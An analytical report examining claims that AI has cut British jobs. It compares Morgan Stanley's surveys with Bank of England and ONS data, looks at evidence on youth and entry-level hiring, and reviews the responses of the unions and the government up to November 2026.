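The survey's results may depend as much on who answers as on what is asked. A team at the University of Nottingham recruits the British panel by telephoning randomly selected companies and confirming each person's job and employer. Participants are unpaid. Yotzov and colleagues consider this approach an advantage because paid online surveys of a specific group, such as senior executives, attract people who pretend to belong to it. They cite research in which these impostors made up as many as 80% of respondents.

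Nobody has shown that AlphaWise had this problem, and Morgan Stanley may have checked its respondents carefully, but it has not said publicly how it found them or whether it paid them. Impostors would help explain why AlphaWise found such large effects on both jobs and productivity, since someone inventing answers about a company has little reason to choose zero. They wouldn't easily explain the ten-point difference between Britain and the United States, because invented answers should be much the same in both countries.

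Genuine respondents can also disagree. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers, who thought AI had increased employment at their companies by 0.33%, whereas American executives thought AI had reduced it by 0.09%. Nearly two-thirds of the British panel are finance chiefs. They know how many people the company employs, but may not know that a warehouse manager left two posts empty after buying new planning software. The panel's respondents also used AI for only about 1.4 hours a week on average, and a quarter didn't use it at all.

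For about ten years, the panel's sales and employment figures have closely followed the national ones, and its executives' forecasts for their own companies have been a useful guide to what happened. That does not prove the executives can judge how many jobs AI has eliminated, which is harder than reporting how many people they employ. The executives AlphaWise surveyed faced the same difficulty, and there is no comparable public record of how accurate their answers have been.

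On the published evidence, differences in the companies' use of AI, their industries and the period covered explain only a small part of the gap. Company size might explain some more, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions or the respondents. Until Morgan Stanley publishes its questionnaire and the make-up of its British sample, the panel is the better guide to British companies in general, and probably to most companies that use AI.

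### Morgan Stanley's second survey

AlphaWise's second survey, reported in May 2026, again found large effects. Across the countries surveyed, companies had cut 12% of roles, left 15% unfilled and made new hires equal to 22%, a net loss of 5%. Britain had a net loss of 6% and Germany a net gain of 1%, according to Pound Sterling Live.

The drop from 8% to 6% in the British figures does not show a trend, because the two surveys covered different companies. The first covered shops, property, transport, health care and cars, and the second covered banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. Job losses may have risen or fallen in all of these industries between the surveys. To find a trend, the bank would have to ask the same questions in the same industries again.

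Comparing the surveys to find a trend would be misleading. The British loss fell by two percentage points from one survey to the next, while the average for all countries rose by one. As a trend, this would mean that AI's effect on jobs was easing in Britain and getting worse elsewhere, which nobody at Morgan Stanley has suggested.

The results also weaken the claim that Britain is the worst affected country. The bank said only that Britain "remains among the most impacted". If the second survey covered the same five countries and again used a simple average, their results must add up to −25. Britain's −6 and Germany's +1 make −5, leaving −20 for the other three, an average loss of nearly 7% each. Rounding could narrow the difference, but on these figures at least one country did worse than Britain.

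British companies in the second survey reported an average productivity gain of 10.3%, the highest of any country, compared with 9.6% overall. Morgan Stanley's European strategists thought this probably reflected a faster spread of AI and a stronger focus on efficiency. Yotzov and colleagues partly support this, since they found more companies using AI in Britain (71%) than in Germany (65%). But the share was higher still in the United States (78%), so a faster spread of AI can't explain why Britain would be ahead of every other country.

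The second survey does help explain the disagreement over size. It found a net job loss of 6% and a productivity gain of about 10% in completely different industries, which makes it less likely that the first survey's numbers were large because of the industries Morgan Stanley picked. In the panel, British finance companies reported no effect on jobs, and information and communications companies and professional firms each reported a loss of 0.2%. AlphaWise's results were far larger in both surveys, which is consistent with the difference coming from how it asks its questions or finds its respondents.

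The two sources also differ on where AI has helped most. British companies reported a slightly smaller productivity gain in AlphaWise's second survey than in its first. In the panel, information and communications companies reported a gain of 0.8%, professional firms 0.5%, and wholesale and retail firms 0.1%. The panel's order is unsurprising, because AI can do more of a programmer's work than a shelf-stacker's.

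### What British companies expect

The panel's forecasts partly support Morgan Stanley's view that its survey was an early warning. British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 1.36% over three years, about ten times the loss they had seen so far. Between February and April 2025 they had expected 0.8%. Across all 30.2 million employees, 1.36% would be about 410,000 jobs. The expected three-year loss is about a sixth of the 8% that AlphaWise reported for a single year.

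British executives who thought AI would cut their workforce expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. The Bank put this question to only about a sixth of the British sample, in January 2026, so the split is approximate. It is consistent with AlphaWise's finding that Britain stood out most for weak hiring.

The forecasts also fit the earlier calculation that British companies were using most of their productivity gains to employ fewer people. British executives expected sales per employee to rise by 1.86%, with 1.36 points coming from a smaller workforce and 0.5 points from higher sales. American executives expected a gain of 2.25% and a job loss of 1.19%, so nearly half of their gain would come from higher sales. German executives expected a smaller gain and almost no job losses, possibly because laws there make it harder to dismiss people.

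Some of the British answers look odd when broken down by industry. Hotels and restaurants expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.2% but to cut jobs by 1.8%. Together, these figures imply that AI would reduce their total sales, and it's hard to see why they would buy it in that case. The scoring is crude and may have produced the mismatch. But these businesses had also faced steep increases in the minimum wage and the payroll tax, and their executives may have attributed to AI job cuts they expected to make because of those increases.

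A similar doubt applies to companies that are already shrinking. In the panel, companies that expected weaker employment growth in 2025 also expected to lose more jobs to AI. AI could be the reason for the weak growth, but it is just as possible that executives who have to cut staff anyway see AI as the way to manage without those workers.

Larger companies were more pessimistic, which may be why 52% of finance chiefs in the Deloitte survey reported by The Straits Times expected AI to reduce headcount within a year. In the central banks' survey, only about 26% of companies in the four countries expected a reduction over three years, and most of those expected a reduction of less than 5%.

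### Official findings up to November 2026

The Office for National Statistics has asked businesses more plainly whether AI has reduced their headcount. Its *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025) reports that 23% of businesses were using AI in late September 2025, days before AlphaWise began its interviews. Of those, 4% said AI had reduced their headcount, which is less than 1% of all businesses.

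AI use then spread, but the share of users reporting job cuts did not grow. The Next Web reported that in the ONS's June 2026 figures, 4% of AI-using businesses again said AI had reduced their headcount. Companies new to AI may have kept the figure down, since they had had little time to change their staffing. If so, experienced users could have been cutting more than before without raising the overall share.

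These figures count businesses, not the jobs each one lost. Large companies use AI more and expect more job losses from it, so the 4% may employ far more than 4% of the people who work at AI-using businesses. But even if they employed a fifth of those people, they would have had to cut their workforces by 40% to produce an overall loss of 8%.

In its November 2026 Monetary Policy Report, the Bank of England again found that AI had almost no effect on the total number of jobs. Companies in the Decision Maker Panel reported an impact close to zero, and the Bank said several recent studies had also found no clear evidence of a national effect. The panel's estimate of AI's contribution to productivity over the past three years had risen to about 0.5%, from 0.29% around the start of the year, but it was still far below the 10% or 11% that AlphaWise's respondents reported.

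The near-zero effect on employment is compatible with the agents' reports that AI made companies less likely to hire or to replace people who left. If a company with 1,000 employees leaves two posts empty because of AI, its managers have changed how they recruit, but employment is only 0.2% lower, which an executive might easily round down to zero.

Companies in the panel had also become more hopeful about productivity. They now expected AI to add about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, up from about 0.6 in the earlier survey. Roughly half of the 0.9 would come from slower growth in employment and half from faster growth in output. The expected effect on jobs had hardly changed, at around 1.4% over three years, while the expected gain in output had more than doubled. If the forecast held for all employers, there would be about 135,000 fewer jobs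 each year than without AI. Because companies expect this to happen mainly through slower hiring, total employment could still rise.

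## Whether AI is closing off jobs for young workers

When companies hire less, people looking for a first job suffer more than people who are already employed. AI could therefore be harming young workers even though the Bank of England finds almost no effect on total employment. Much of the reaction to the 8% figure was about this possibility, and the survey provides some evidence for it.

### What the survey found by experience

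Insurance Journal reported that British employers were most likely to cut jobs requiring two to five years' experience, but across all five countries Morgan Stanley found the heaviest losses among beginners.

Both statements can be true, because one is about Britain and the other is about five countries together. Suppose companies in each of the other four countries lost ten posts for beginners and six for people with two to five years' experience, while British companies lost six for beginners and ten for the more experienced group. The five countries together would have lost 46 posts for beginners and 34 for the more experienced group, even though Britain lost more of the second kind.

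The statements may also measure different things. "Most likely to cut" suggests a count of employers, whereas the bank's summary counts roles. If 30 employers each cut one job for workers with three years' experience, and ten employers each cut five jobs for beginners, more employers have cut experienced workers' jobs even though beginners have lost more jobs overall. The bank hasn't published British figures by experience, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

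Companies most often retrained or redeployed workers with two to ten years' experience. A British employee with three years' experience might therefore have lost a post but stayed with the company, which wasn't possible for a beginner who was never hired.

The second survey had a similar result. Jobs held by people with less than ten years' experience were the most likely to be cut or left unfilled, but companies said candidates with two to ten years' experience would be their most attractive hires over the next year. Pound Sterling Live described graduate hiring as fairly resilient at "around 40%", but didn't explain what the percentage measures. Neither survey's published results break down new hires by experience, so nobody can use them to calculate a net job loss for beginners.

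### Youth unemployment

Bloomberg reported the survey alongside a youth unemployment rate of 13.7%, which represented 561,000 people aged 18 to 24, according to FE News. The rate is a share of those working or looking for work, so it leaves out students who don't want a job.

The rate kept rising in early 2026. It was 14% in the February figures, according to Poddar (2026), in *UK job vacancies hit post-pandemic low as hiring slows*, and 14.7% in the May figures, which Work Foundation's *Youth unemployment rises to highest level in more than a decade* (2026) called the highest for over ten years. Some reports used the rate for 16 to 24-year-olds, which is higher. Elton (2026), in *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*, put it at 16.1% in February. The difference between that figure and January's 13.7%, which covers a narrower age group, could easily be mistaken for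 a sudden jump. The rate for 16 to 24-year-olds was 15.8% in December to February, up from 14.6% a year earlier, according to Student Times' *Youth Unemployment Rises Across UK as Job Market Tightens for Young People* (2026).

These rates are bad but not unprecedented. Youth unemployment was consistently higher between late 2008 and early 2015, as Full Fact's *Youth unemployment is not at its ‘highest ever’ levels* (2026) pointed out after the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, told Parliament in February that it was at its highest ever. A weak economy can therefore produce rates like these without generative AI.

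The number of people aged 16 to 24 not in education, employment or training (NEET) has changed much less. It was 971,000 at the end of 2024 and 957,000 a year later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nearly one million young people in UK not in work or education* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026) gives a figure of 959,000 for July to September 2026, which was 12.7% of the age group and 22,000 lower than in the previous quarter. Students who are looking for work count as unemployed but not as NEET, so some of the rise in youth unemployment may have come from students who couldn't find part-time jobs.

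Both measures rely on a household survey with a low response rate. But the Institute for Fiscal Studies used administrative records and also found a serious decline. Its *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026) reported in May that the recent fall in youth employment was approaching the size of the falls during the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis.

The Decision Maker Panel's estimate of a 0.14% job loss amounts to about 42,000 jobs over three years. About 4.1 million people aged 18 to 24 were working or looking for work in late 2025. If every lost job would have gone to an unemployed person in that age group, AI would have added about one percentage point to the group's unemployment rate. This assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that an effect too small to notice in national employment could matter to young people.

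AI could matter much more in future. The panel's latest forecast implies about 135,000 fewer jobs each year than there would be without AI. On the same assumption, one year of that shortfall would add more than three percentage points to the rate.

### Vacancies for beginners

Adzuna, whose count The Independent cited alongside the survey, found that entry-level vacancies had fallen by nearly a third since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The count covers graduate jobs, apprenticeships, internships and junior posts that don't require a degree. According to HR Grapevine's *Entry-level jobs plummet since ChatGPT's rise* (2025), their share of all vacancies fell from 28.9% to 25%.

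Those shares imply that all other vacancies fell by about 17%. More than half of the entry-level decline therefore matches a general fall in hiring, and AI is only one possible reason for the rest. Decision Marketing's *Entry-level jobs plummet as UK businesses turn to AI* reports that James Neave, Adzuna's head of data science, called AI a major factor.

Graduate vacancies fell 45.6% in the year to July 2026, to 8,383, according to City AM's *Graduate jobs market slumps to new low*. Entry-level vacancies fell only 8%, to 192,864, slightly less than the 9.6% fall in vacancies of all kinds.

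The 192,864 vacancies probably include graduate jobs, although City AM describes them as non-graduate. If vacancies fell 8% to reach that number, there were a little under 210,000 a year earlier, which is the total that Bloomberg's *Young Britons Face Worst Jobs Market Since Covid After Tax Hike* (2025) gave for July 2025 with graduate jobs included. If the newer figure also includes them, graduate jobs made up about 7% of entry-level vacancies in 2025 but more than 40% of the decline over the following year, and other entry-level vacancies fell by only about 5%. That would mean beginners without degrees did better that year than the average jobseeker.

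The graduate figure may overstate the fall. FashionUnited's *UK graduate job market weakens as entry-level vacancies hit lowest level* reported that Indeed, another job site, had found a fall of only about 7% in a year, which Indeed attributed to costs and economic uncertainty. The two sites may define graduate jobs differently or have measured different months. One advertisement can also recruit for dozens of places on a training scheme, so the number of advertisements is an imperfect guide to the number of jobs.

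### Is AI the reason companies hire fewer juniors?

The best-known evidence is American. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) used payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Egan gives the relative decline as 13% and *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) gives it as 16%, probably because they cite different versions of the study. Because the decline is relative, it doesn't mean that 16% of these young people lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected.

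In Britain, Teeselink estimated that companies highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior roles, which seems consistent with this. Teeselink compared how employment changed at more and less exposed companies after ChatGPT's release. This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if something else hit the more exposed companies harder at about the same time.

Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work, rather than AI, has closed off jobs for young workers. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach a beginner who is at home, so companies that moved to remote or hybrid work had a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. When Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations on both measures, the correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers who look only at AI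 could easily mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

To separate the two, they used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. By 2025, the share of new hires going to juniors was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than in 2019 in all four countries. (The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* (2026) gives this as 8 to 11 per cent, which would be a smaller fall.) The share fell both because senior hiring rose and because the number of entry-level hires dropped by 14% to 29%.

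They then estimated how much further the junior share had fallen in occupations one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) more exposed to AI or to remote work. Financial analysts are about one standard deviation above the average for remote work, and carpenters are about one below it.

| Exposure | Fall in junior share, measured alone | Fall with both included |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | 1.69 points | 1.42 points |
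| AI | 1.34 points | 0.41 points |

When the calculation includes remote work, more than two-thirds of AI's apparent effect disappears, while the effect of remote work hardly changes. Comparing companies instead of regions gave a similar result. Companies that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired proportionally fewer juniors than otherwise similar companies that hadn't.

This is good evidence that AI didn't cause the whole decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI caused part of it. The analysis pools four countries, so the estimates may not hold for Britain alone. Lambert and Schindler had data on which companies adopted remote work but no comparable data for AI, so they relied on estimates of which tasks AI could speed up. Their figures stop in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Schindler said that AI "may well still matter for junior hiring", which is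 more cautious than the university's headline.

The two causes may also be connected. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine could then take over. If so, remote work started the decline and AI could prolong it. The article dates the start of the decline to early 2022, before ChatGPT, although Lambert and Schindler put the clear break late that year.

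Other research is just as divided. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American companies adopting AI employed fewer juniors, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissing more. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records and found little effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites the research firm Revelio Labs as blaming AI for much of a 35% fall in American entry-level job advertisements over 18 months, but Lambert and Schindler reached a different conclusion using Revelio's hiring records.

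The most recent British study is *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), by a member of the Bank of England's staff. It combined several measures of exposure to AI to divide occupations into three groups. Between 2023 and early 2026, online job advertisements fell 15% in the most exposed group, 10% in the middle group and 6% in the least exposed. They fell 23% in customer service and 22% in administrative work. Both are common first jobs for people without degrees, so AI's effect on the young may reach well beyond graduates. But the study doesn't separate junior from senior vacancies, and Schlicht concluded that it was too early to attribute the decline confidently to AI, since remote work, labour costs and excess hiring after the pandemic were also possible causes from the same period.

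### Which young people each explanation covers

Higher labour costs mainly affect young people who would have worked in shops, bars, restaurants and warehouses. Helen Gray, quoted by Vigar, said that retail and hospitality, where jobs are disappearing, often give people their first experience of work. Entry-level vacancies on Adzuna fell most in health care, hospitality and logistics in the year to July, according to HR Brew's *World of HR*, and AI can do little of the manual work in those industries.

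The payroll tax is a poor explanation for the youngest workers, however, because employers pay no national insurance for staff under 21, as a minister reminded MPs in a debate recorded by Westminster Brief. The minimum wage is a much better explanation. It rose from £8.60 to £10 an hour for people aged 18 to 20 in April 2025, or about 16%. The total cost of a full-time worker on the adult minimum wage, including the tax, rose by 10.4%. Workers aged 21 to 24 became more expensive through both the wage and the tax.

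Neither change explains much of the fall in graduate recruitment. A graduate on £30,000 cost about 2.6% more to employ after April 2025, which is unlikely to have eliminated nearly half of graduate vacancies. AI is a more plausible cause, because new graduates in consulting, finance and software often do the research, drafting and basic coding that AI does well.

Even so, AI can't explain all of the graduate decline. City AM reported that KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy and consulting firms, cut its graduate intake from 1,399 in 2023 to 942. Companies set their intakes months in advance, so firms that began cutting early were relying on much weaker AI, or on what they expected AI to become. A slump in demand for consultants would also have led firms to hire fewer graduates.

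Labour costs probably affect more people than AI does. Graduate vacancies on Adzuna fell by about 7,000 in a year, while 713,000 people aged 16 to 24 were unemployed in early 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because vacancies are counted at one moment and not totalled over the year, but they are so far apart that lost graduate jobs are unlikely to account for most youth unemployment. AI's share would be larger if it is also reducing clerical and customer service jobs, as Schlicht's figures suggest it might be.

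Egan noted that ordinary downturns also hit younger and less experienced workers hardest, so some young people may be out of work even if neither cause affects the young in particular.

### What workers fear

Randstad found that 27% of British workers feared AI would eliminate their jobs within five years. Those fears are weak evidence of how many jobs AI has eliminated or will eliminate. The British companies in the Decision Maker Panel expected to lose 1.36% of jobs to AI over three years. They may be too optimistic, but unlike most of their employees, they decide how many people to recruit.

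People can also be afraid for reasons unrelated to their own employer, such as news stories about AI, including ones about this survey. Young people have more reason to worry about what AI will do because they have more of their careers ahead of them, so greater fear among them wouldn't show that they had lost more jobs.

A poll of workers is particularly weak evidence about young people because it leaves out those who have not found a job. If AI does its damage by stopping companies from hiring beginners, the poll would miss the people harmed most. Fear of AI could itself do some harm by discouraging students from careers that would have had room for them.

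### Where future senior staff would come from

Companies that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced staff. Andrew Bailey raised this worry in December 2025, and the World Economic Forum warned that cutting junior posts could weaken succession plans and stop older workers from passing on what they know. It added that companies without young recruits might be slower to adopt AI.

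Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring shows why a sensible company might do it anyway. A junior is worth something for the work they do now and something for the senior employee they may become:

Value of a junior = (yearly surplus from their work + yearly chance of promotion × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + chance of promotion + chance of leaving)

The surplus is what the junior's work is worth to the company minus their pay, and it can be negative while they are learning. Suppose a junior loses the company £5,000 a year and each year has a 25% chance of becoming a senior, who is worth £100,000 to the company, and a 10% chance of leaving. With interest at 5%, the junior is worth £50,000. If AI takes over the routine work that used to pay for part of the training, and the yearly loss rises to £15,000, the junior's value falls to £25,000. The company will hire fewer juniors, even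 though the work of its senior staff is as valuable as before.

AI could also have the opposite effect. If it helped juniors learn twice as fast, raising their chance of promotion to 50% a year, the same junior would be worth about £54,000 despite the larger loss. Bailey allowed for something like this when he said junior staff who worked with AI might still advance.

Each company also has a reason to let others do the training. In the original example, if rivals raise the junior's yearly chance of leaving from 10% to 35%, the junior's value to the company drops from £50,000 to about £31,000. When the junior leaves, another employer benefits from the training instead of the company that paid for it. Companies in the second survey wanted people with two to ten years' experience, but they can't all get them by hiring from each other, since anyone with two years' experience in 2028 has to start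 work in 2026.

Schlicht, drawing on Friebel and colleagues (2026), says one possible result is that companies once shaped like a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom, become more like a diamond, with most staff in the middle. A diamond can last for some years because companies have already trained the people in the middle, but the middle will shrink as they are promoted or retire unless enough beginners replace them.

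There is no evidence yet of a general shortage of experienced staff in Britain, and it is too early to expect one. Whether one develops also depends on how much senior work AI can do by the mid-2030s, when this year's beginners would have had ten years' experience. If AI can do most of it, companies won't need the people they didn't train, but those people will still have lost the years in which they would have learned a profession.

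## What unions asked for and what the government did

A company that trains beginners may lose them to a rival, which is one reason for the government to get involved. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, gave another in the Morning Star's report on the survey. She said AI could become another tool for driving down wages and concentrating wealth unless unions and regulators helped to shape its use. She asked for "genuine consultation", investment in retraining and stronger rights at work, and wanted companies to share any productivity gains with their workers.

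### The TUC's plan

The TUC had already set out Bell's requests before the survey, in a five-point AI strategy it launched in August 2025 alongside a poll of more than 2,600 adults. Half of those polled thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business over the future of AI, and 17% disagreed, according to Quinn in *Unions Call for Urgent AI Strategy Change to Protect Jobs*.

In July 2026 the TUC repeated the strategy in evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC takes a calmer view than much of the press did. It calls a "rapid collapse" in employment unlikely and expects uneven disruption, with young people, women and some regions suffering most.

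The evidence lists the measures but mostly doesn't explain how each would affect a company considering job cuts, so the effects in this table are inferred from what the main measures would require.

| TUC proposal | Effect on a decision to cut jobs | Effect on posts left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to bargain over AI and other new technology | The company has to negotiate first, so cuts take longer and may cost it concessions | Some, if the union bargains over staffing levels |
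| Workplace AI impact assessments | Managers have to set out the likely effects before they act | Some, if the assessment counts future vacancies |
| Workers in a third of board seats at companies with more than 250 employees | Directors hear objections early, but can outvote them | The same |
| A duty on directors to put long-term success first | Directors can more easily resist investors who want quick savings | A future shortage of senior staff becomes a reason to recruit |
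| Higher employer spending on training | Retraining existing staff becomes more likely | Some, if the money goes to beginners |
| "Good work" conditions on public contracts | Cutting jobs could cost the company public money | Some, if the conditions cover recruitment |
| Stronger benefits for people between jobs | None directly | None |

Impact assessments would do the most to address the problem Rebecca Hinds described, of boards cutting jobs before measuring AI's effects. A company would find it harder to abolish 50 posts without evidence if it first had to list the tasks the AI would take over. But it could treat the assessment as a formality, and the TUC itself wants better funding for the bodies that enforce workplace rules.

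The TUC agrees with Hinds that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear, and says this is largely because employers exclude workers from decisions about AI. Some of its evidence is out of date, such as a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when using AI tools from early 2025.

A company could fully meet Bell's demand to share any gains from AI by paying its remaining staff more, without recruiting anyone, and that would not help the people it never hired. The TUC cites Teeselink's finding that highly exposed British companies cut junior positions by 5.8% while average pay rose by more than £1,300, though part of that increase may reflect the loss of lower-paid juniors.

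### Kendall's speech two days after the survey

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, gave her first speech on AI in that post at Bloomberg's London offices on 28 January 2026. Bloomberg had reported the survey two days earlier, so the date and venue make the speech look like a reply to it.

Liz Kendall's speech was probably not a response to the Morgan Stanley survey. Its published text, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026), does not mention Morgan Stanley or the 8% figure, although the government removed two political passages from it. Her department's evidence review, published the same day, doesn't cite the survey either. Her main announcement, a Future of Work Unit, came from a recommendation in the Pissarides Review of January 2025, according to *DSIT Announcement* (2026), a statement by the Institute for the Future of Work, which ran the review. The TUC and the employers'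 group CBI had already agreed to join the unit's expert panel, which would have been hard to arrange in two days. Kendall may have had the survey in mind when she chose her words, but nothing published with the speech shows it.

She spoke about job losses more bluntly than ministers often do. "Some jobs will go," she said, and others would replace them. She acknowledged worries about entry-level graduate jobs in finance, business and law, and about hospitality and retail, and said the government would "not be a bystander".

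The unit was to study AI's effect on work and coordinate help from several departments. Kendall also raised the government's target for the number of workers trained in AI by 2030 from 7.5 million to 10 million, including at least two million in small and medium-sized businesses. A new £27 million programme, TechLocal, would help people, particularly women, into entry-level technology jobs.

Mike Clancy, general secretary of the union Prospect, joined the panel and asked for a coordinated workforce plan, which the speech had not offered. He wanted to make sure that cuts to junior and graduate jobs would not leave the country short of skilled people later (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*).

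MPs questioned Kendall a week later, on 4 February, in an exchange recorded in Hansard's *AI* (2026). Lorraine Beavers, a Labour MP, asked for her assessment of AI's effect on employment. Kendall said AI would displace some jobs, without estimating how many, and was creating others, including 15,000 in the government's five AI growth zones, areas it had chosen for data centres and related investment. When Beavers asked about unions, Kendall said they would be at the heart of the changes and mentioned Clancy's place on the panel. The Conservative Alan Mak then asked about copyright, and nobody mentioned the survey during the exchange.

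The 15,000 jobs equal about 0.05% of British employees. AI might create other jobs too, but Kendall was comparing a specific gain with a loss of unknown size.

### The June package for young people

Kendall returned to the subject on 8 June at a government summit on AI adoption. Concern about AI was particularly acute among young people, she said, and a main reason was its possible effect on first jobs. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, announced several kinds of help:

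- An Early Careers Jobs Alliance, with an initial £20 million, would bring unions and businesses together to study how entry-level work was changing and how to redesign it. Clancy would co-chair it, and its first report was due in the autumn.
- School leavers with few or no qualifications would get free summer courses in AI. Those who completed one would have a guaranteed apprenticeship. The scheme would start in the North West and expand nationally in 2027.
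- In the North East, a trial would offer on-the-job training and placements to young people already out of work and education.
- TechFirst, a £187 million scheme to give one million young people technology skills, would have a new target of reaching 400,000 pupils in the most disadvantaged schools.

Kendall also said that workers should have a say in how their employers introduce AI, and that change "should be done with them and not to them". Bell had asked for much the same. Kendall didn't propose a legal right to a say, but she did announce a prize for the best examples of companies using AI in ways that helped workers.

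Most of the money, more than £200 million, would go to helping businesses adopt AI, including £100 million for a scheme matching British companies with British AI suppliers, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*.

On the same day, the government folded the four-month-old Future of Work Unit into the AI Economics Institute, a larger joint organisation of the Treasury and Kendall's department. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the institute researches AI's effects and does not set policy. Its chair is Simon Johnson, the Nobel Prize-winning economist who had warned with Acemoglu and Autor that automation could make human expertise less valuable. Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI* reports that, around the time of his appointment, he told the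 Financial Times that companies were using AI mainly to cut staff.

### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and scrapped Kendall's department. He made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Narayan would lead a new AI Taskforce, whose main tasks were to improve public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

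At the start of October, Narayan said the government needed a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, he promised that working people would never be left to bear the cost of AI. This closely resembles Kendall's statement to MPs in February that the government would never leave people to cope on their own.

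In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison fits the TUC's case for impact assessments and properly funded enforcement. But the inspectors had a law to enforce, and Narayan promised no new employment rights. His statement that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" was about public safety.

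John Healey, the chancellor, then promised £10 million a year for research into how AI would reshape jobs. The same package gave another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for dangers. Healey wanted an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

In November the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked what ministers were doing about AI and entry-level jobs. Andrew Western replied for the Department for Work and Pensions that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", though the government was watching for it. His answer, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), is consistent with the Bank of England's finding of almost no effect on total employment. It is harder to reconcile with Johnson's remark, unless companies were aiming to cut staff and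 had not yet managed to. It also doesn't fully address the question about entry-level jobs, because a company can stop recruiting school leavers without replacing any of its workers.

### What had changed by the end of November

The unit launched with its most substantial publication on jobs, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). The review found that hiring was falling faster in jobs more exposed to AI, but that nobody had established whether AI was the cause. The unit intended to publish regular updates on measures such as job advertisements, business use of AI and how early-career workers were faring, if departments could agree on how to do so.

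Later publications did not answer the question about jobs. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study, run with the unit, of how much AI speeds up common workplace tasks. The AI Economics Institute's prospectus sets out its research plans. In late November Fookes asked how the government was monitoring graduate and entry-level jobs. Western replied on 30 November that it was "actively monitoring" AI's impact and pointed to £23 million for the institute. His reply, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), gives no figures for graduate or entry-level jobs.

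The institute could still produce the evidence that the Morgan Stanley survey lacks. It is working with the tax authority and the ONS to see what data they can share, and it has inherited access to LinkedIn's hiring data. If it could link payroll records to companies' use of AI, it could compare companies that use AI with those that don't, which AlphaWise could not do. The 33 organisations that volunteered to share information about AI in their workplaces are less useful for this. Many of them sell technology, and none are supermarkets or property companies, although Morgan Stanley's first survey covered both industries.

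Progress on training is easier to measure, but ministers have counted courses rather than people. The total rose from over one million courses in January to 1.7 million by April, or roughly 230,000 a month. About 190,000 a month from then on would bring the total to ten million by the start of 2030. But someone who takes three courses counts three times, so the number of people trained could be much lower. Western still described ten million workers as an "ambition" in November. He also said the government was supporting more than 400,000 young people through TechFirst, but did not say how many had finished any training.

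The law had changed least. The TUC credits the Employment Rights Act with strengthening collective bargaining, but in July it was still asking for a right to bargain over AI, impact assessments and workers on boards. Western's November answers mention none of these. Kendall had promised in June to legislate for an AI Growth Lab, where companies could test AI products, but the lab was meant to speed up AI adoption.

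Unions had gained some influence without new laws, through Clancy's two appointments and the institute's promise to keep consulting them. The government had also moved a little towards the TUC's idea of attaching conditions to public money. Under its Data Centre Covenant, it would expect data centres that received its help to create jobs and offer young people paid apprenticeships.

### Would these measures bring back missing vacancies?

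Britain stood out in the survey for weak hiring. Stronger redundancy rights would do little about most of the gap between Britain and the other countries, because a company that leaves a post empty makes nobody redundant. Stronger rights could also discourage recruitment a little. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to hire before its AI was ready, recruiting and later dismissing someone cost £10,000, and the company broke even after a year. If stricter rules raised that cost to £15,000, it would take 18 months to break even.

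Bargaining over AI could do more, because a union could ask a company to keep its trainee places. But most of the people a union represents already have jobs. A deal that rules out redundancies but lets the workforce shrink as people leave would suit both the company and its staff, and school leavers who might have filled those posts have no part in the talks. Clancy's workforce plan addresses this problem more directly than most of the TUC's proposals do.

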